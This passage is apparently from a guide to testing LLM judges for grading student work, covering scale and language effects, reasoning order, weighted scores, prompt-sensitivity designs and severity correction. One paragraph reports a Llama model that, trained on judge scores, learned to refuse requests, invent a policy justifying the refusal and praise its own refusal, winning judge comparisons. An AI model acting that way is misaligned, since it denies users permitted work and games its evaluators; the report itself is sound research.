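On the 0.74 to 1.48 scale, Korean instructions raised disagreement by 25 points on Arena-Hard and 28 on LiveCodeBench. Not every language other than English had this effect. On Arena-Hard, the same scale produced 63.8% disagreement with Chinese instructions and 31.8% with Japanese ones.

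How often the judge gives the maximum score may explain much of this. Across four sets of tasks, it gave the maximum, 1.48, to 33.9% of answers when the instructions were in English, 21.9% in Korean, 14.3% in Chinese and 38.7% in Japanese. If the judge rounds a 1.48 down to 1.4, the converted score is 89, which is just far enough below 100 to count as a disagreement, so a small change in how the judge rounds could look like a large change in its judgement.

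The comparison also leaves open whether Korean instructions made the judge stricter, because each Korean score was compared with a Korean score on the 0 to 5 scale, not with the English score for the same answer. Testing the two languages only on an ordinary scale would have missed the interaction between language and scale, and testing them only on the 0.74 to 1.48 scale would have exaggerated the role of language.

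Schools don't mark from 0.74 to 1.48, but some use scales that don't start at zero. Italian universities, for example, pass students with marks from 18 to 30. The closest scale in the experiment was 3 to 15. With English instructions, disagreement on that scale ranged from 8.4% to 27.7% depending on the task, compared with 4.8% to 20.0% on the 0 to 10 scale. A school with an unusual scale could have the judge mark from 0 to 5 or 0 to 10 and then convert the marks with a formula.

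## Scoring with and without written reasoning

Telling a model to write only the mark makes replies easier to collect, but it also removes any explanation the model would have written first. The marks may get worse as a result, depending on the model and whether it can still use hidden reasoning before it replies.

### Four procedures

A judge model can produce a mark in four ways. In the ice example, the replies might look like this:

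| Procedure | Visible reply | What the mark can depend on |
|---|---|---|
| Score only | 1 | The prompt |
| Score, then explanation | 1, because the pupil does not mention volume | The prompt |
| Explanation, then score | The pupil does not mention volume, so 1 | The prompt and the explanation |
| Hidden reasoning, then score | 1 | The prompt and the hidden reasoning |

Each token a model writes depends on the prompt and the tokens before it, and the model cannot go back and change earlier tokens. If it writes a mark of 1 before its explanation, the explanation can't affect the mark. If it had happened to write a 2, it would probably have gone on to justify the 2.

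The request for an explanation can still change the mark, because the model reads it as part of the prompt before writing anything. If the first two procedures give different marks, the cause is the wording of the prompt or chance.

A reasoning model writes working text before its visible reply, and users usually see little or none of it. The instruction to return only the score applies to the visible reply, so the model can still compare the answer with the rubric at length before writing "1". Unless the user has turned reasoning off to save time and money, the model is following the third procedure with the explanation hidden. GPT-4 Turbo, the model in the Arabic trials, had no hidden stage, so the same instruction made the mark almost the first thing it wrote.

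Turning off a model's reasoning mode doesn't always stop it from writing out its reasoning. In *Thinking Inertia*, Lei, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested six models on general questions with their reasoning modes off or at the lowest setting. Nearly all replies to open-ended questions still contained visible reasoning, and 62% did even when the prompt asked for the answer "without any reasoning". On multiple-choice questions, the same request cut the share from 46% to 5%. A teacher therefore has to check the replies as well as the settings to know whether a model wrote out its reasoning.

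### The argument for reasoning first

Under the points scheme for the ice question, a model that explains first can write that the pupil has the idea of "lighter than water" but leaves out density and equal volumes, so the answer earns one point out of two. Each of these steps can then influence the mark. A model that writes only the mark has to do all of this in the computation for a single token. Explaining first also keeps the model from giving a bad mark and then writing an explanation to justify it.

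However, a mistake in the explanation can carry over into the mark. If the model begins by wrongly writing that the pupil has explained why ice floats, it becomes more likely to give a 2. Reasoning should therefore help most when marking involves several steps, such as checking and adding up points, and least when the mark is an overall impression of a familiar kind of essay.

The results of Lei and colleagues roughly fit this. Asking for a direct answer left accuracy on yes-or-no questions at about 85%, but lowered it by about 15 percentage points on open-ended ones. Choosing a mark from a short scale is closer to answering a yes-or-no question, especially if the prompt contains a standard answer. Forcing the reply to begin with the answer lowered accuracy more. Averaged across four models, it fell from 84% to 33% on open-ended questions and from 84% to 75% on yes-or-no questions. Software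 that lets a model write only a score imposes a similar restriction, although none of these tasks was grading.

### Early tests of the order

*Exploring LLM Prompting Strategies for Joint Essay Scoring and Feedback Generation* (Stahl, Nehring and colleagues, 2024) tested the order by having Mistral-7B, a small open model, score the ASAP school essays.

| Prompt | Average QWK |
|---|---|
| Score only | 0.529 |
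| Score, then explanation | 0.513 |
| Explanation, then score | 0.533 |
| Score, then feedback | 0.517 |
| Feedback, then score | 0.527 |

Asking for an explanation before the score worked 0.020 better than asking for it afterwards, but only 0.004 better than asking for a score alone. It did worse than the score alone on two of the eight sets of essays. The text of the paper gives the best result as 0.553, but the figures for the eight sets average 0.533. The comparison with the score alone is also uneven, because the prompts that asked for explanations included the rubric, while the score-only prompt gave just the range of marks. The rubric and written reasoning together therefore added almost nothing. Hou, Ciuba and Li (2025) still adopted the explanation-first order for their own prompts in *Improve LLM-based Automatic Essay Scoring with Linguistic Features* because it had scored best.

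Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024) tested whether strict reply formats make models reason worse in *Let Me Speak Freely?*. They compared free text with formats such as JSON on mathematics and logic puzzles, and found that stricter formats usually lowered accuracy. But on a puzzle about the last letters of words, GPT-3.5 Turbo in JSON mode always put its answer before its reasons, like a grader giving a score before explaining it. The order may therefore have lowered accuracy, rather than the format itself.

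Unreadable replies explain some of the other drops in accuracy. Claude 3 Haiku's accuracy on school mathematics fell from 87% to 23% when the prompt prescribed the JSON fields, but about 60% of its JSON replies on that task were unreadable. When Tam and colleagues retested GPT-4o mini with an enforced schema, it solved 86% of the letter puzzles, compared with 76% in the older JSON mode and 83% in free text. On mathematics, it scored 92% with the enforced schema and 95% in free text.

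Strict formats often helped with classification, where the model picks a label from a fixed list. Grading on a short scale is more like classification than a letter puzzle, so these experiments are weak evidence that asking for only a score makes grading worse. But they are a good reason to put the explanation before the score in any format that has both.

### Agreement with people

More recent results on the order also come from outside schools. *BoRP* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared three procedures on 700 chatbot conversations that experts had rated from 1 to 5. The reasons were one sentence long. The table shows agreement with the experts as Krippendorff's alpha, which, like QWK, corrects for chance and penalises large differences more than small ones.

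| Judge | Score only | Score, then reason | Reason, then score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.565 | 0.564 | 0.245 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.620 | 0.587 | 0.577 |
| Qwen3-Max | 0.697 | 0.733 | 0.690 |

All three models did worst when they gave the reason before the score. Qwen2.5-14B's agreement with the experts fell sharply, but its correlation with them fell only from 0.58 to 0.48. Much of the lost agreement must therefore have come from scores becoming harsher, more lenient or differently spread.

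Qwen3-Max gave its best scores when it had to write the score before the reason, so the written reason can't have improved them, though Sun and colleagues take the result as confirmation that stronger models benefit from explicit reasoning. The prompt for that procedure still included an instruction to work out a rationale first and base the score on it. That instruction may have helped, or the difference may be partly chance.

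#### Hidden reasoning and student work

The best evidence on hidden reasoning in grading comes from Khan Academy, an education non-profit. In *The Impact of LLM Self-Consistency and Reasoning Effort on Automated Scoring Accuracy*, Frohn (2026) gave five models 900 conversations in which students explained their answers to mathematics questions. The models judged whether each student had met each of two or three criteria, and Frohn compared these decisions, 2,100 in all, with the majority verdict of three human raters. The table shows agreement (Cohen's kappa) at each level of hidden reasoning.

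| Model | None or minimal | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Not available | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.77 |

More reasoning improved accuracy overall, but the effect differed between models. GPT-5.4 gained 0.06 from a little reasoning and almost nothing from more. The two smaller GPT models did worse with a little reasoning than with none. In a sample of 20 conversations, Gemini 3 Flash produced no hidden reasoning at the low setting, and its agreement there was the same as at the minimal setting. At the medium setting it averaged 716 tokens of reasoning, and its agreement rose by 0.07.

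Every prompt asked for up to 25 words of reasoning before the verdict, so these results show what hidden reasoning adds to a short written explanation, not to a bare score. The effect may be different for essays. Frohn cites another study by Yoshida from 2025, in which the reasoning models o3-mini and o4-mini agreed with experts on TOEFL essays less than GPT-4o mini did, which does not reason before replying. The disagreement was partly due to the models giving higher marks than the experts.

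Fox, Samra and Jung (2026), in *LLM Performance on a Real, Double-Marked GCSE Benchmark*, did ask for scores alone. They used 32,534 answers to mock GCSE papers from their company, Medly AI, each marked by two examiners. (GCSEs are national exams that pupils in England, Wales and Northern Ireland take at 16.) The models received the question, the mark scheme and the answer, and returned one whole number. In English, GPT-5.5 with reasoning off reached an average QWK of 0.75 with the two examiners, compared with 0.65 between the examiners. In mathematics, Gemini 3.5 Flash, also with reasoning off, reached 0.86, compared with 0.84 between the examiners.

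Uto's calculation suggests that a model's agreement with human marks can exceed the agreement between two people, because each person's marks contain errors. The English result is also rough, since it comes from eight questions and is the best result from many models. Fox and colleagues didn't test higher reasoning settings, so more reasoning might have improved the marks. But a current model with a mark scheme can evidently grade well without writing any reasoning, even in mathematics.

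### Agreement with stronger models

Two other studies from 2026 compared judges' scores with those of stronger models rather than people. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3 judges with and without reasoning as they scored model outputs from 0 to 9. Reasoning brought the scores closer to those of the larger model gpt-oss-120b for every size of judge except the smallest, which often skipped its reasoning. Reasoning made much less difference after the researchers trained the judges on the larger model's scores. The larger model also reasons before it scores, which may have favoured judges that do the same.

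Liu and colleagues then used the reasoning judges to train other models, and the results show why agreement with a strong model is not enough. One Llama model learned to refuse requests, invent a policy that justified the refusal, and add an assessment that the refusal was appropriate. These replies got high scores from gpt-oss-120b and, with GPT-4.1 as the judge, won about 90% of creative-writing comparisons against Gemini 2.0 Flash.

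*From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, September 2026) tested the order of verdict and critique. Two judges decided whether answers to medical and scientific questions met particular criteria, and the majority verdict of three stronger models counted as correct. Giving the verdict before the critique was the most accurate procedure in five of eight settings. The judges accepted more of the answers that met a criterion when they gave the verdict first than when they gave the critique first, but they also accepted more of those that did not.

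Zhang and colleagues suggest that a wrong critique can mislead a weak judge. That could explain why judges did worse when they wrote the critique first, but not why they often did better when they added a critique after the verdict than when they gave only a verdict. The later critique could not affect the verdict, so this difference must come from the prompt or from chance. One of the judges, GPT-OSS-20B, is from a family of reasoning models and may have done hidden reasoning under all three procedures.

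### Consistency and the spread of scores

In the same study, Zhang and colleagues ran each judgement five times, and the verdicts matched most often when judges gave only a verdict. They also told the judges to apply the criteria strictly, neutrally or permissively. Verdicts changed least across these instructions when they were followed by a critique, but this is not clearly an advantage, because a judge told to be stricter should sometimes change its verdict.

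Frohn measured consistency only with hidden reasoning off or minimal, and so did not test whether more of it would make the verdicts more or less consistent. Agreement between repeated runs was high (kappa between 0.89 and 0.97). GPT-5.4 was more consistent than the much cheaper GPT-5.4 Nano (0.94 against 0.89) but agreed less with the human raters (0.70 against 0.75).

Writing out its reasoning first makes a model look more certain of its score. When a model scores something, it gives each possible score a probability. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, measured how widely these probabilities were spread when judges scored model outputs from 1 to 9. For GPT-4o, the standard deviation was about 0.8 points when it gave only a score and 0.3 points when it explained briefly first. The spread was also narrower after an explanation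 in every other comparison they report.

A narrow spread of scores after one explanation doesn't mean that another run would give the same score. Suppose half of the explanations a model might write for the ice answer mention that volume is missing, and these lead to a 1 in 95% of cases and a 2 in the rest. The other half omit this, and lead to a 2 in 95% of cases and a 1 in the rest. After any one explanation the score looks almost certain, but two complete runs would give the same score only half the time.

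### Probability-weighted scores

A program normally records the score that the model writes, which is often simply the most likely one. It can instead average all the allowed scores, weighting each by its probability:

weighted score = Σ x · p(x)

Here x is an allowed score and p(x) is its probability, rescaled so that the probabilities of the allowed scores add up to 1. The table shows invented score probabilities for two answers to the ice question.

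| Answer | p(0) | p(1) | p(2) | Most likely score | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First pupil | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.35 | 1 | 0.60 + 0.70 = 1.30 |
| Second pupil | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 1 | 0.60 + 0.10 = 0.70 |

Both pupils would normally get a 1, but the weighted scores show that the model rates the first answer higher. Weighting also removes the randomness of sampling a single score. It works best when the model gives a score without an explanation, because an explanation puts most of the probability on one mark.

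Wang and colleagues tested this on pairs of model-written answers for which the better answer was known. The judge scored each answer separately. The table shows the percentage of pairs in which the better answer scored higher, with each tie counted as half a pair.

| Judge | Most likely score, after explanation | Most likely score, bare | Weighted score, after explanation | Weighted score, bare |
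|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.1 | 84.0 | 87.4 | 88.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69.6 | 72.2 | 72.7 | 79.3 |

Each judge did best when it scored without explaining first and its possible scores were weighted by probability. For GPT-4o, explaining first helped slightly when only the most likely score counted and hurt slightly when the scores were weighted. Across all the judges and tests in which the judge gave scores, weighted scores were better without an explanation in 30 of 40 comparisons.

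Most of the benefit of weighting comes from breaking ties. GPT-4o's most likely bare scores were equal for 17% of the pairs, and the weighted scores picked the better answer in 72% of those. Ties count as half, so breaking them adds 0.17 × (0.72 − 0.50), or about 3.7 points of the 4-point gain from 84.0 to 88.0. A school that awards only whole marks would have to round the weighted scores and would lose most of the gain. When Wang and colleagues rounded them, GPT-4o's result fell to 85.2.

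Weighted scores are therefore more useful for ranking students or for finding borderline answers that a person should check. They don't correct a judge that is too harsh on every answer, and the program can calculate them only if the model's provider reveals the probabilities.

### Explanations for students and appeals

A score without a written rationale doesn't show students how to improve or give reviewers any reasoning to check. *Comparison of Scoring Rationales Between Large Language Models and Human Raters* (2025) lists written rationales as one advantage of language models over older scoring programs, because rationales make scores more transparent.

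A model's written rationale may not be the cause of its score. It cannot be if it comes after the score, and although a rationale that comes first may influence the score, parts of the prompt can affect it more. When Schneider and colleagues changed the prompt, for example, ChatGPT's rating of an answer rose but its stated reasoning hardly changed. If a reasoning model gives a short explanation after the score, that explanation may also omit the parts of its hidden reasoning that affected the score.

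An explanation can still be useful in an appeal, because the reviewer has to decide whether the mark follows from the rubric, not how the model arrived at it. The reviewer can check a claim that the pupil did not mention volume, for example, against the pupil's answer. But a fluent defence of a wrong mark could sway the reviewer, who should therefore mark the answer before reading the explanation. To test whether omitting volume lowered the mark, a teacher can add it to the answer and have the model grade the answer again.

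Stahl and colleagues asked 12 people to rate feedback that Mistral-7B had written on school essays. The raters found the feedback more helpful when the model had written only feedback than when it had also given a score. They also rated feedback alone as better suited to the students' age, with an average of 5.75 out of 7, compared with 5.21 for feedback that followed a score. A school could therefore ask for a score alone first and request feedback separately, as long as it presents the feedback as advice on the answer and not as the reason for the mark.

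## How to test a grading prompt for sensitivity

If a teacher changes a prompt and the marks change, the cause could be the new language, the new wording or chance. Comparing two prompts can't show which, especially if they differ in several ways, as they did in the Arabic trials. A tester has to grade the same answers with a planned set of prompts and compare the results with human marks. The procedure below uses 300 past answers and would suit a large school or an exam board.

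1. Two experts mark all 300 answers separately. The tester also records any student groups to compare, such as native speakers and second-language learners.
2. The tester sets aside 200 of the answers at random for a final test.
3. The model grades the other 100 answers with every version of the prompt, twice each. The tester saves the full replies, including unreadable ones.
4. From these results, the tester estimates the effect of each change, chooses a prompt and works out any correction for severity.
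5. The school writes down what result would be acceptable. The model then grades the 200 reserved answers with the old prompt and the chosen one.
6. The school repeats the final test, preferably on newly marked answers, whenever the model, the exam or the student population changes.

### Which prompts to compare

A school with Spanish answers could vary five factors, each with two versions.

| Factor | First version | Second version |
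|---|---|---|
| Instruction language | Spanish | English |
| Content language | Original Spanish | English translation |
| Rubric | Absent | Present |
| Standard answer | Absent | Present |
| Reply format | Mark only | Reasons, then mark |

Content here means the question, the student's answer and any rubric or standard answer. Combining the two versions of all five factors in every possible way gives 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 32 prompts. For each factor, the prompts form 16 pairs that differ only in that factor, and the average difference in grades within the pairs is the factor's effect. The 32 prompts include one entirely in the students' language with both a rubric and a standard answer, a combination the Arabic trials lacked. The full set also shows any interactions between factors, such as English instructions helping only when there is a rubric.

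Testing half of the prompts is enough to estimate each factor's main effect and the interaction between any two factors. The tester starts from the plainest prompt (all in Spanish, with no rubric or standard answer, asking only for the mark) and keeps the prompts that differ from it in an even number of factors.

| Languages | What the four prompts add to the plainest version |
|---|---|
| All Spanish | Nothing; rubric and standard answer; rubric and reasons; standard answer and reasons |
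| All English | Nothing; rubric and standard answer; rubric and reasons; standard answer and reasons |
| English instructions, Spanish content | Rubric; standard answer; reasons; all three |
| Spanish instructions, English content | Rubric; standard answer; reasons; all three |

No two of these 16 prompts differ in only one factor, so the tester has to compare group averages instead of pairs of prompts. Eight prompts have English instructions and eight have Spanish ones. Four prompts in each group include a rubric, and the other factors split just as evenly, so their effects cancel out when the tester compares the two averages.

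The smaller design can't distinguish an interaction between two factors from one among the other three. If mixing languages seemed to lower the marks, the cause could instead be a combined effect of the rubric, the standard answer and the reply format. Three-way effects are usually small, and a school that gets a surprising result can run the remaining 16 prompts. A school that would never translate its pupils' answers can drop content language and run all 16 combinations of the other four factors.

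### Telling language apart from wording and chance

Two prompts in different languages also differ in wording, and even one prompt can give different marks each time it runs. Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, separated wording from chance by having judges grade every item four times, twice with each of two wordings. The cost of rewording is then:

cost = agreement between two runs of one wording − agreement between the two wordings

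If a judge gives the same mark on 95% of repeated runs and on 88% of comparisons between wordings, rewording lowers agreement by 7 percentage points. Another judge might give the same mark on only 70% of repeated runs and 68% of comparisons between wordings. Its drop is only 2 points, but it isn't more stable, because its marks change so often by chance that there is little agreement left for rewording to reduce. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore don't interpret the drop for any judge whose repeated runs agree less than 90% of the time.

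One study tested 25 judges on 880 items. The judges decided whether statements were true, rated the coherence of summaries from 1 to 5, and chose the better of two passages or two replies. Rewording the prompt lowered agreement on all four tasks. Agreement fell most on the coherence ratings, by about three times as much as on the next most affected task. Of the four tasks, rating on a scale is the closest to grading.

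A bad paraphrase can make a consistent judge look inconsistent. The researchers withdrew an earlier version of JudgeSense partly because one of its instructions reversed the meaning of the answers. They now check automatically that both wordings allow the same answers, frame the question in the same direction, use the task's vocabulary and are not nearly identical. These checks can't prove that two wordings require the same judgement, so a colleague should also read them and say whether any of the wordings would change how a person grades.

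A language comparison needs at least three wordings in each language, preferably written independently rather than translated from one original. Suppose the average marks are 2.9, 3.1 and 3.3 with three Spanish wordings, and 3.0, 3.2 and 3.4 with three English ones. The averages for the two languages differ by 0.1, with a standard error of about 0.16, so there is no evidence of a language effect. A researcher who tried only the first Spanish wording and the last English one would report a difference of half a point.

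Grading 100 answers with 16 prompts, each in three wordings and run twice per wording, takes 9,600 gradings. *Close in Order, Off in Scale* (Rangel and Davalos, 2026) gives list prices for marking American school essays with open models. At those prices, the test would cost about $3 with Gemma-4-31B and $69 with Kimi-K2.6, which writes much longer reasoning. The experts' time would cost far more.

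Repeated runs are necessary even at temperature 0, the least random setting. Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues (2026), in *Machine—human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments*, used GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash to mark psychology assignments from three British universities. Each model marked 165 of the assignments five times. Agreement between runs ranged from 0.968 to 0.999, where 1 is perfect, but the least consistent model gave 13% of those assignments a different degree class in at least one run.

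### Testing translations

*Does the Judge Prefer English?* (Yin, 2026) tested how translation affects judges' choices, using 419 pairs of answers. In each pair, one answer follows the instruction better than the other. A model translated the instruction and both answers into Chinese and into a mix of Chinese and English. Four judges then chose the better answer in every version, seeing the answers in both orders.

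Translation changed between 10.7% and 14.4% of the verdicts, depending on the judge and version. Swapping the order of the two English answers changed a similar share, 12.1% on average. Yin didn't repeat identical prompts, so we don't know how many verdicts would have changed by chance. But after translation, more verdicts went from right to wrong than from wrong to right. When the text was in Chinese, GPT-4.1 Mini's accuracy fell from 77.9% to 71.7%, and 14.1% of its verdicts changed between right and wrong. This implies that about 10% went from right to wrong and about 4% from wrong to right. All four judges were significantly less accurate in both translated versions.

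Yin tested whether the judges preferred English by asking them to compare the better answer with its Chinese translation. They called between 82% and 98% of these comparisons a tie, and usually chose the Chinese version in the rest. A judge can therefore be less accurate in a language without being biased against it.

The result also depends on whether the translations kept the faults in the answers. An automatic check for empty fields, large drops in length and changed numbers flagged 19 of the 419 items, and leaving those out lowered the rates of change only slightly. But a translation that turned "pesa menos" (weighs less) into "is less dense" would pass this check, so a bilingual person has to compare the texts.

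Yin recommends five checks for studies with multilingual judges. The checks were designed for judges that choose between two answers, but most are easy to adapt to grading.

| Check | Version for students' answers |
|---|---|
| Swap the order of the two answers | Reverse the order of the graded examples or the criteria |
| Translate or paraphrase the material | Use several wordings in each language |
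| Compare equivalent answers | Mark an answer and its checked translation separately, and see whether the marks match |
| Audit the translations | Have a bilingual teacher confirm that the pupil's mistakes are still there |
| Report subsets with intervals or paired tests | Give results by question, expert mark and student group |

### What to measure

Two prompts can agree equally well with an expert and still give many pupils different marks. In this invented example, an expert marks 100 pupils on a scale from 0 to 5, with a pass mark of 3. Ten pupils get a 1, 40 get a 2, 40 get a 3 and 10 get a 4. A Spanish prompt and an English prompt each make 26 errors of one point:

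- 10 pupils get a 3 instead of a 2
- 10 pupils get a 2 instead of a 3
- 3 pupils get a 2 instead of a 1
- 3 pupils get a 1 instead of a 2

| Measure | Spanish prompt | English prompt |
|---|---|---|
| QWK with the expert | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Average difference from the expert | 0 | 0 |
| Same mark as the expert | 74 pupils | 74 pupils |
| Passes | 50 pupils | 50 pupils |

Suppose both prompts make the same error on six pupils, four of them at the pass mark, and their other errors affect different pupils. If the school switched prompts, 40 of the 100 pupils would get a different mark, and 32 of those would pass with one prompt and fail with the other. A report should therefore include direct counts of changed marks and of changes between pass and fail. It should also include the same counts for two runs of the same prompt, because chance alone may explain some of the 40 changed marks.

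Class averages can also hide unfairness to a group. Suppose 20 of the pupils are second-language learners, and the English prompt wrongly fails six of them and marks the other 14 correctly. Their marks are then 0.3 points too low on average, though the class average is exactly right. Such a pattern is plausible because Corsi and colleagues found that complex sentences were associated with higher marks from the models but not from human markers, and sentence complexity can vary with a student's language background. The report should also give the number of unreadable replies for each group and each expert mark, since discarding them can make a prompt look more accurate than it is.

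#### The paired bootstrap

A difference in QWK needs an interval that shows how much it could vary with a different set of pupils. The tester draws 100 pupils at random from the 100, with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all. The tester then calculates QWK for both prompts on this sample and subtracts one from the other. After the tester repeats these steps 2,000 times, the middle 95% of the differences form the interval.

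The method is called paired because each draw uses the same pupils for both prompts. Answers that are hard to mark with either prompt then affect both QWKs, and these effects largely cancel out when the two are compared. If a pupil has several marks from different wordings and runs, the tester should draw them all together. Otherwise, 96 gradings of one answer would count as evidence from 96 pupils.

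Rangel and Davalos used this method to compare 18 open models on 1,000 essays. The best, GLM-5.2, reached a QWK of 0.604, and the much smaller Gemma-4-31B reached 0.578. The interval for the difference ran from −0.007 to 0.061, so 1,000 essays weren't enough to establish that GLM-5.2 was better. When they used only 50 essays, the interval around a single model's QWK was typically ±0.18. Uncertainty shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so 200 essays would give about ±0.09.

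The design with 16 prompts produces 15 estimates, five for single factors and ten for interactions. If none of the effects were real and the estimates were independent, there would still be a 54% chance that at least one 95% interval excluded zero. The tester should therefore name the one or two most important comparisons in advance, or correct for multiple tests, as Corsi and colleagues did.

### Variance components and dependability

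Lee Cronbach and colleagues developed generalizability theory in the 1960s and 1970s to measure how much of the variation in test scores comes from the students and how much from the testing conditions. Applied to a judge model, it can show whether to spend money on more runs or more prompt wordings.

In a hypothetical test, a judge marks the work of 100 students twice with each of five prompt wordings. A standard analysis of variance gives a mean square for each source of variation, from which the tester can calculate the variance components.

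| Source | Mean square | Calculation | Variance component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 8.45 | (8.45 − 0.45) / (5 × 2) | 0.80 |
| Wordings | 10.45 | (10.45 − 0.45) / (100 × 2) | 0.05 |
| Students × wordings | 0.45 | (0.45 − 0.05) / 2 | 0.20 |
| Runs | 0.05 | None needed | 0.05 |

The component for wordings reflects severity, since some wordings lead to higher marks for everyone. The one for students × wordings is larger and reflects wordings that raise some students' marks and lower others'. The dependability coefficient, Φ, is the students' share of the variance in the final marks:

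Φ = σ²ₛ / (σ²ₛ + σ²w/W + σ²ₛw/W + σ²ᵣ/(W × R))

Here σ²ₛ, σ²w, σ²ₛw and σ²ᵣ are the four components in the order the table lists them. W is the number of wordings the school averages over for each final mark, and R is the number of runs per wording.

| Procedure for each final mark | Φ | Typical error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| One wording, one run | 0.80 / 1.10 = 0.73 | 0.55 |
| One wording, average of ten runs | 0.80 / 1.055 = 0.76 | 0.50 |
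| Five wordings, one run each | 0.80 / 0.86 = 0.93 | 0.24 |

Running one wording ten times hardly helps, because the effects of that wording remain. Running five wordings once each takes half as many runs and gives much more dependable marks. If the school only wants to rank students, it can leave the component for wordings out of the formula, because a wording that is equally harsh on everyone doesn't change the order. For a fixed pass mark, the component has to stay in. The tester should handle language separately, since a school chooses between two particular languages instead of drawing from many. The tester can calculate the components within each language and then compare the average marks.

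A high Φ doesn't make the marks valid. If a judge rewards long sentences however the prompt is worded, that bias counts as variation between students and raises Φ. Using several models doesn't solve this. In the study by Corsi and colleagues, all three models were wrong in the same direction on 63.4% of assignments, compared with the 18.8% expected if their errors were independent. The models agreed with one another most at Manchester Metropolitan University, where they agreed least with the human marks.

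### Correcting severity

A school that knows its judge is half a point too harsh can correct for this by adding half a point to every mark. Kucia and colleagues calculated how many human-marked essays are needed to detect such a bias. They started with five essays, drew 10,000 bootstrap samples and formed a 95% interval for the average difference between the judge's marks and the human marks. If the interval included zero, they added five more essays and repeated the calculation.

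For at least half of the combinations of model, prompt and trait in each essay collection, 5 or 10 essays were enough. But with the full rubric, Llama 3.1 70B marked the ASAP 2.0 essays only 0.05 points too low on average, and detecting this took 515 essays in one part of the collection and 1,460 in another. A rough formula explains the range:

N ≈ (1.96 × standard deviation of the errors / average error)²

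The published figures imply a standard deviation of about 0.86 points for the ASAP essays, so the formula gives a sample size of about 1,130 essays. Grammar marks in the ELLIPSE collection were 1.04 points too low with the short prompt. For those marks, the formula gives fewer than two essays, so the procedure stopped at its minimum of five.

Detecting a bias takes fewer essays than measuring it precisely enough to correct it. With five grammar marks, the 95% interval for the bias would extend about 0.8 points in each direction, so the right correction could be anywhere from 0.3 to 1.8 points. Measuring the bias to within 0.1 points would take about 150 essays. The procedure also tests for bias after every five essays and stops at the first positive result, which raises the chance of a false alarm above the 5% expected from a single test. A school should therefore set the number of essays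 in advance.

Corsi and colleagues calculated corrections from some assignments and tested them on others. Adding 3.9 marks out of 100 to all of Claude's marks reduced its average error from 7.39 to 6.71 and raised QWK from 0.393 to 0.459. A correction made no reliable difference to Gemini, which had little bias to begin with.

Adding a constant to every mark doesn't correct marks that are too close together. The models' combined marks were 11.6 too high for assignments that humans had marked below 50 and 11.9 too low for those they had marked 70 or above. Corsi and colleagues tried to correct this by stretching the marks to match the human spread, which magnifies random errors along with real differences. For Claude, this raised QWK further, to 0.491, but the average error rose to 7.58, slightly worse than with no correction.

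#### Calibration with human marks

Rangel and Davalos tried a more flexible correction. They used a small set of human-marked essays to choose cut-points, the values at which a judge's score should become a 2, a 3 and so on. They then tested the cut-points on other essays. The table shows the average QWK when 100 human-marked essays were used to choose the cut-points.

| Basis of the mark | QWK |
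|---|---|
| Best open model, uncorrected | 0.575 |
| Best open model with cut-points | 0.538 |
| Average of three models with cut-points | 0.621 |
| Number of words alone | 0.688 |
| Average of three models and number of words | 0.758 |

Cut-points made the single model worse, because its whole-number scores left few places to put them. The best method combined the three models with essay length, and it slightly exceeded the 0.745 reported for agreement between human markers on this collection. It also worked fairly well on essay questions outside the calibration set, with an average QWK of 0.74, but it did worse than the uncorrected model on one question with unusually long essays.

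Much of the improvement comes from essay length, which a good marker might ignore. The human marks had a rank correlation of 0.73 with length, compared with 0.42 for the typical model's marks. Using length as a feature brings the marks closer to the experts' marks whether or not the experts were right to favour long essays, and pupils could exploit it by padding. Rangel and Davalos advise against using length for consequential decisions.

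### Acceptance thresholds

The usual minimum QWK of 0.70 comes from a framework published in 2012 by Williamson, Xi and Breyer at ETS, an American testing organisation. Under the same framework, a program's agreement with people may be at most 0.10 lower than the agreement between two people, and its average mark may differ from the human average by at most 0.15 standard deviations. Judge A, which gave every answer one point too many, had a QWK of 0.80 but would fail the limit on average marks.

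The newer results give several reasons not to rely on a QWK threshold of 0.70 alone. With 400 human-marked essays for calibration, Rangel and Davalos got a QWK of 0.706 from word counts alone, so a program that never reads the essays would pass. Stretching Claude's marks moved its QWK closer to the threshold but increased its average error. Small samples also make the score uncertain. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 0.748 on 50 essays, but the interval ran from 0.588 to 0.853, so its true agreement could be clearly too low or better than that of human markers.

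A fixed threshold also makes little sense where human graders agree much less with each other, as on ELLIPSE. The limit on the gap from human agreement helps with this, but neither it nor the threshold can limit how many pupils pass or fail because of the prompt.

A school can instead set limits on the consequences. For example, it could require that the judge reverse no more pass decisions than a second expert does, both overall and in each student group. The two sets of expert marks from the first step show how many the second expert reverses. The unfavourable end of the interval for the judge's reversals should meet this limit. If the school only required that the judge not be significantly worse than the second expert, the judge would pass most easily on a sample too small to show a difference.

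### Choosing on one set and testing on another

The highest score among many prompts nearly always overstates how well that prompt grades. Suppose all 16 prompts have a true QWK of 0.60 and the tester compares them on 100 answers. With the uncertainty that Rangel and Davalos found, the highest of 16 independent results would average about 0.71, and the school would think it had found a prompt above the threshold. The overstatement is smaller in practice because all the prompts grade the same answers, so their results tend to rise and fall together. Testing the chosen prompt on the 200 reserved answers removes the overstatement.

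Corsi and colleagues split their 761 assignments in this way. They tried 27 prompts on 153 assignments, which appear to be the essays from the June 2026 experiment on rubric detail, and used the other 608 only to test each model's best prompt. In the larger study, the full rubric increased Gemini's average error by 1.26 marks out of 100 but made almost no difference to Claude or GPT. The earlier experiment had left the direction of the effect on Gemini unclear. None of the three best prompts included the full rubric.

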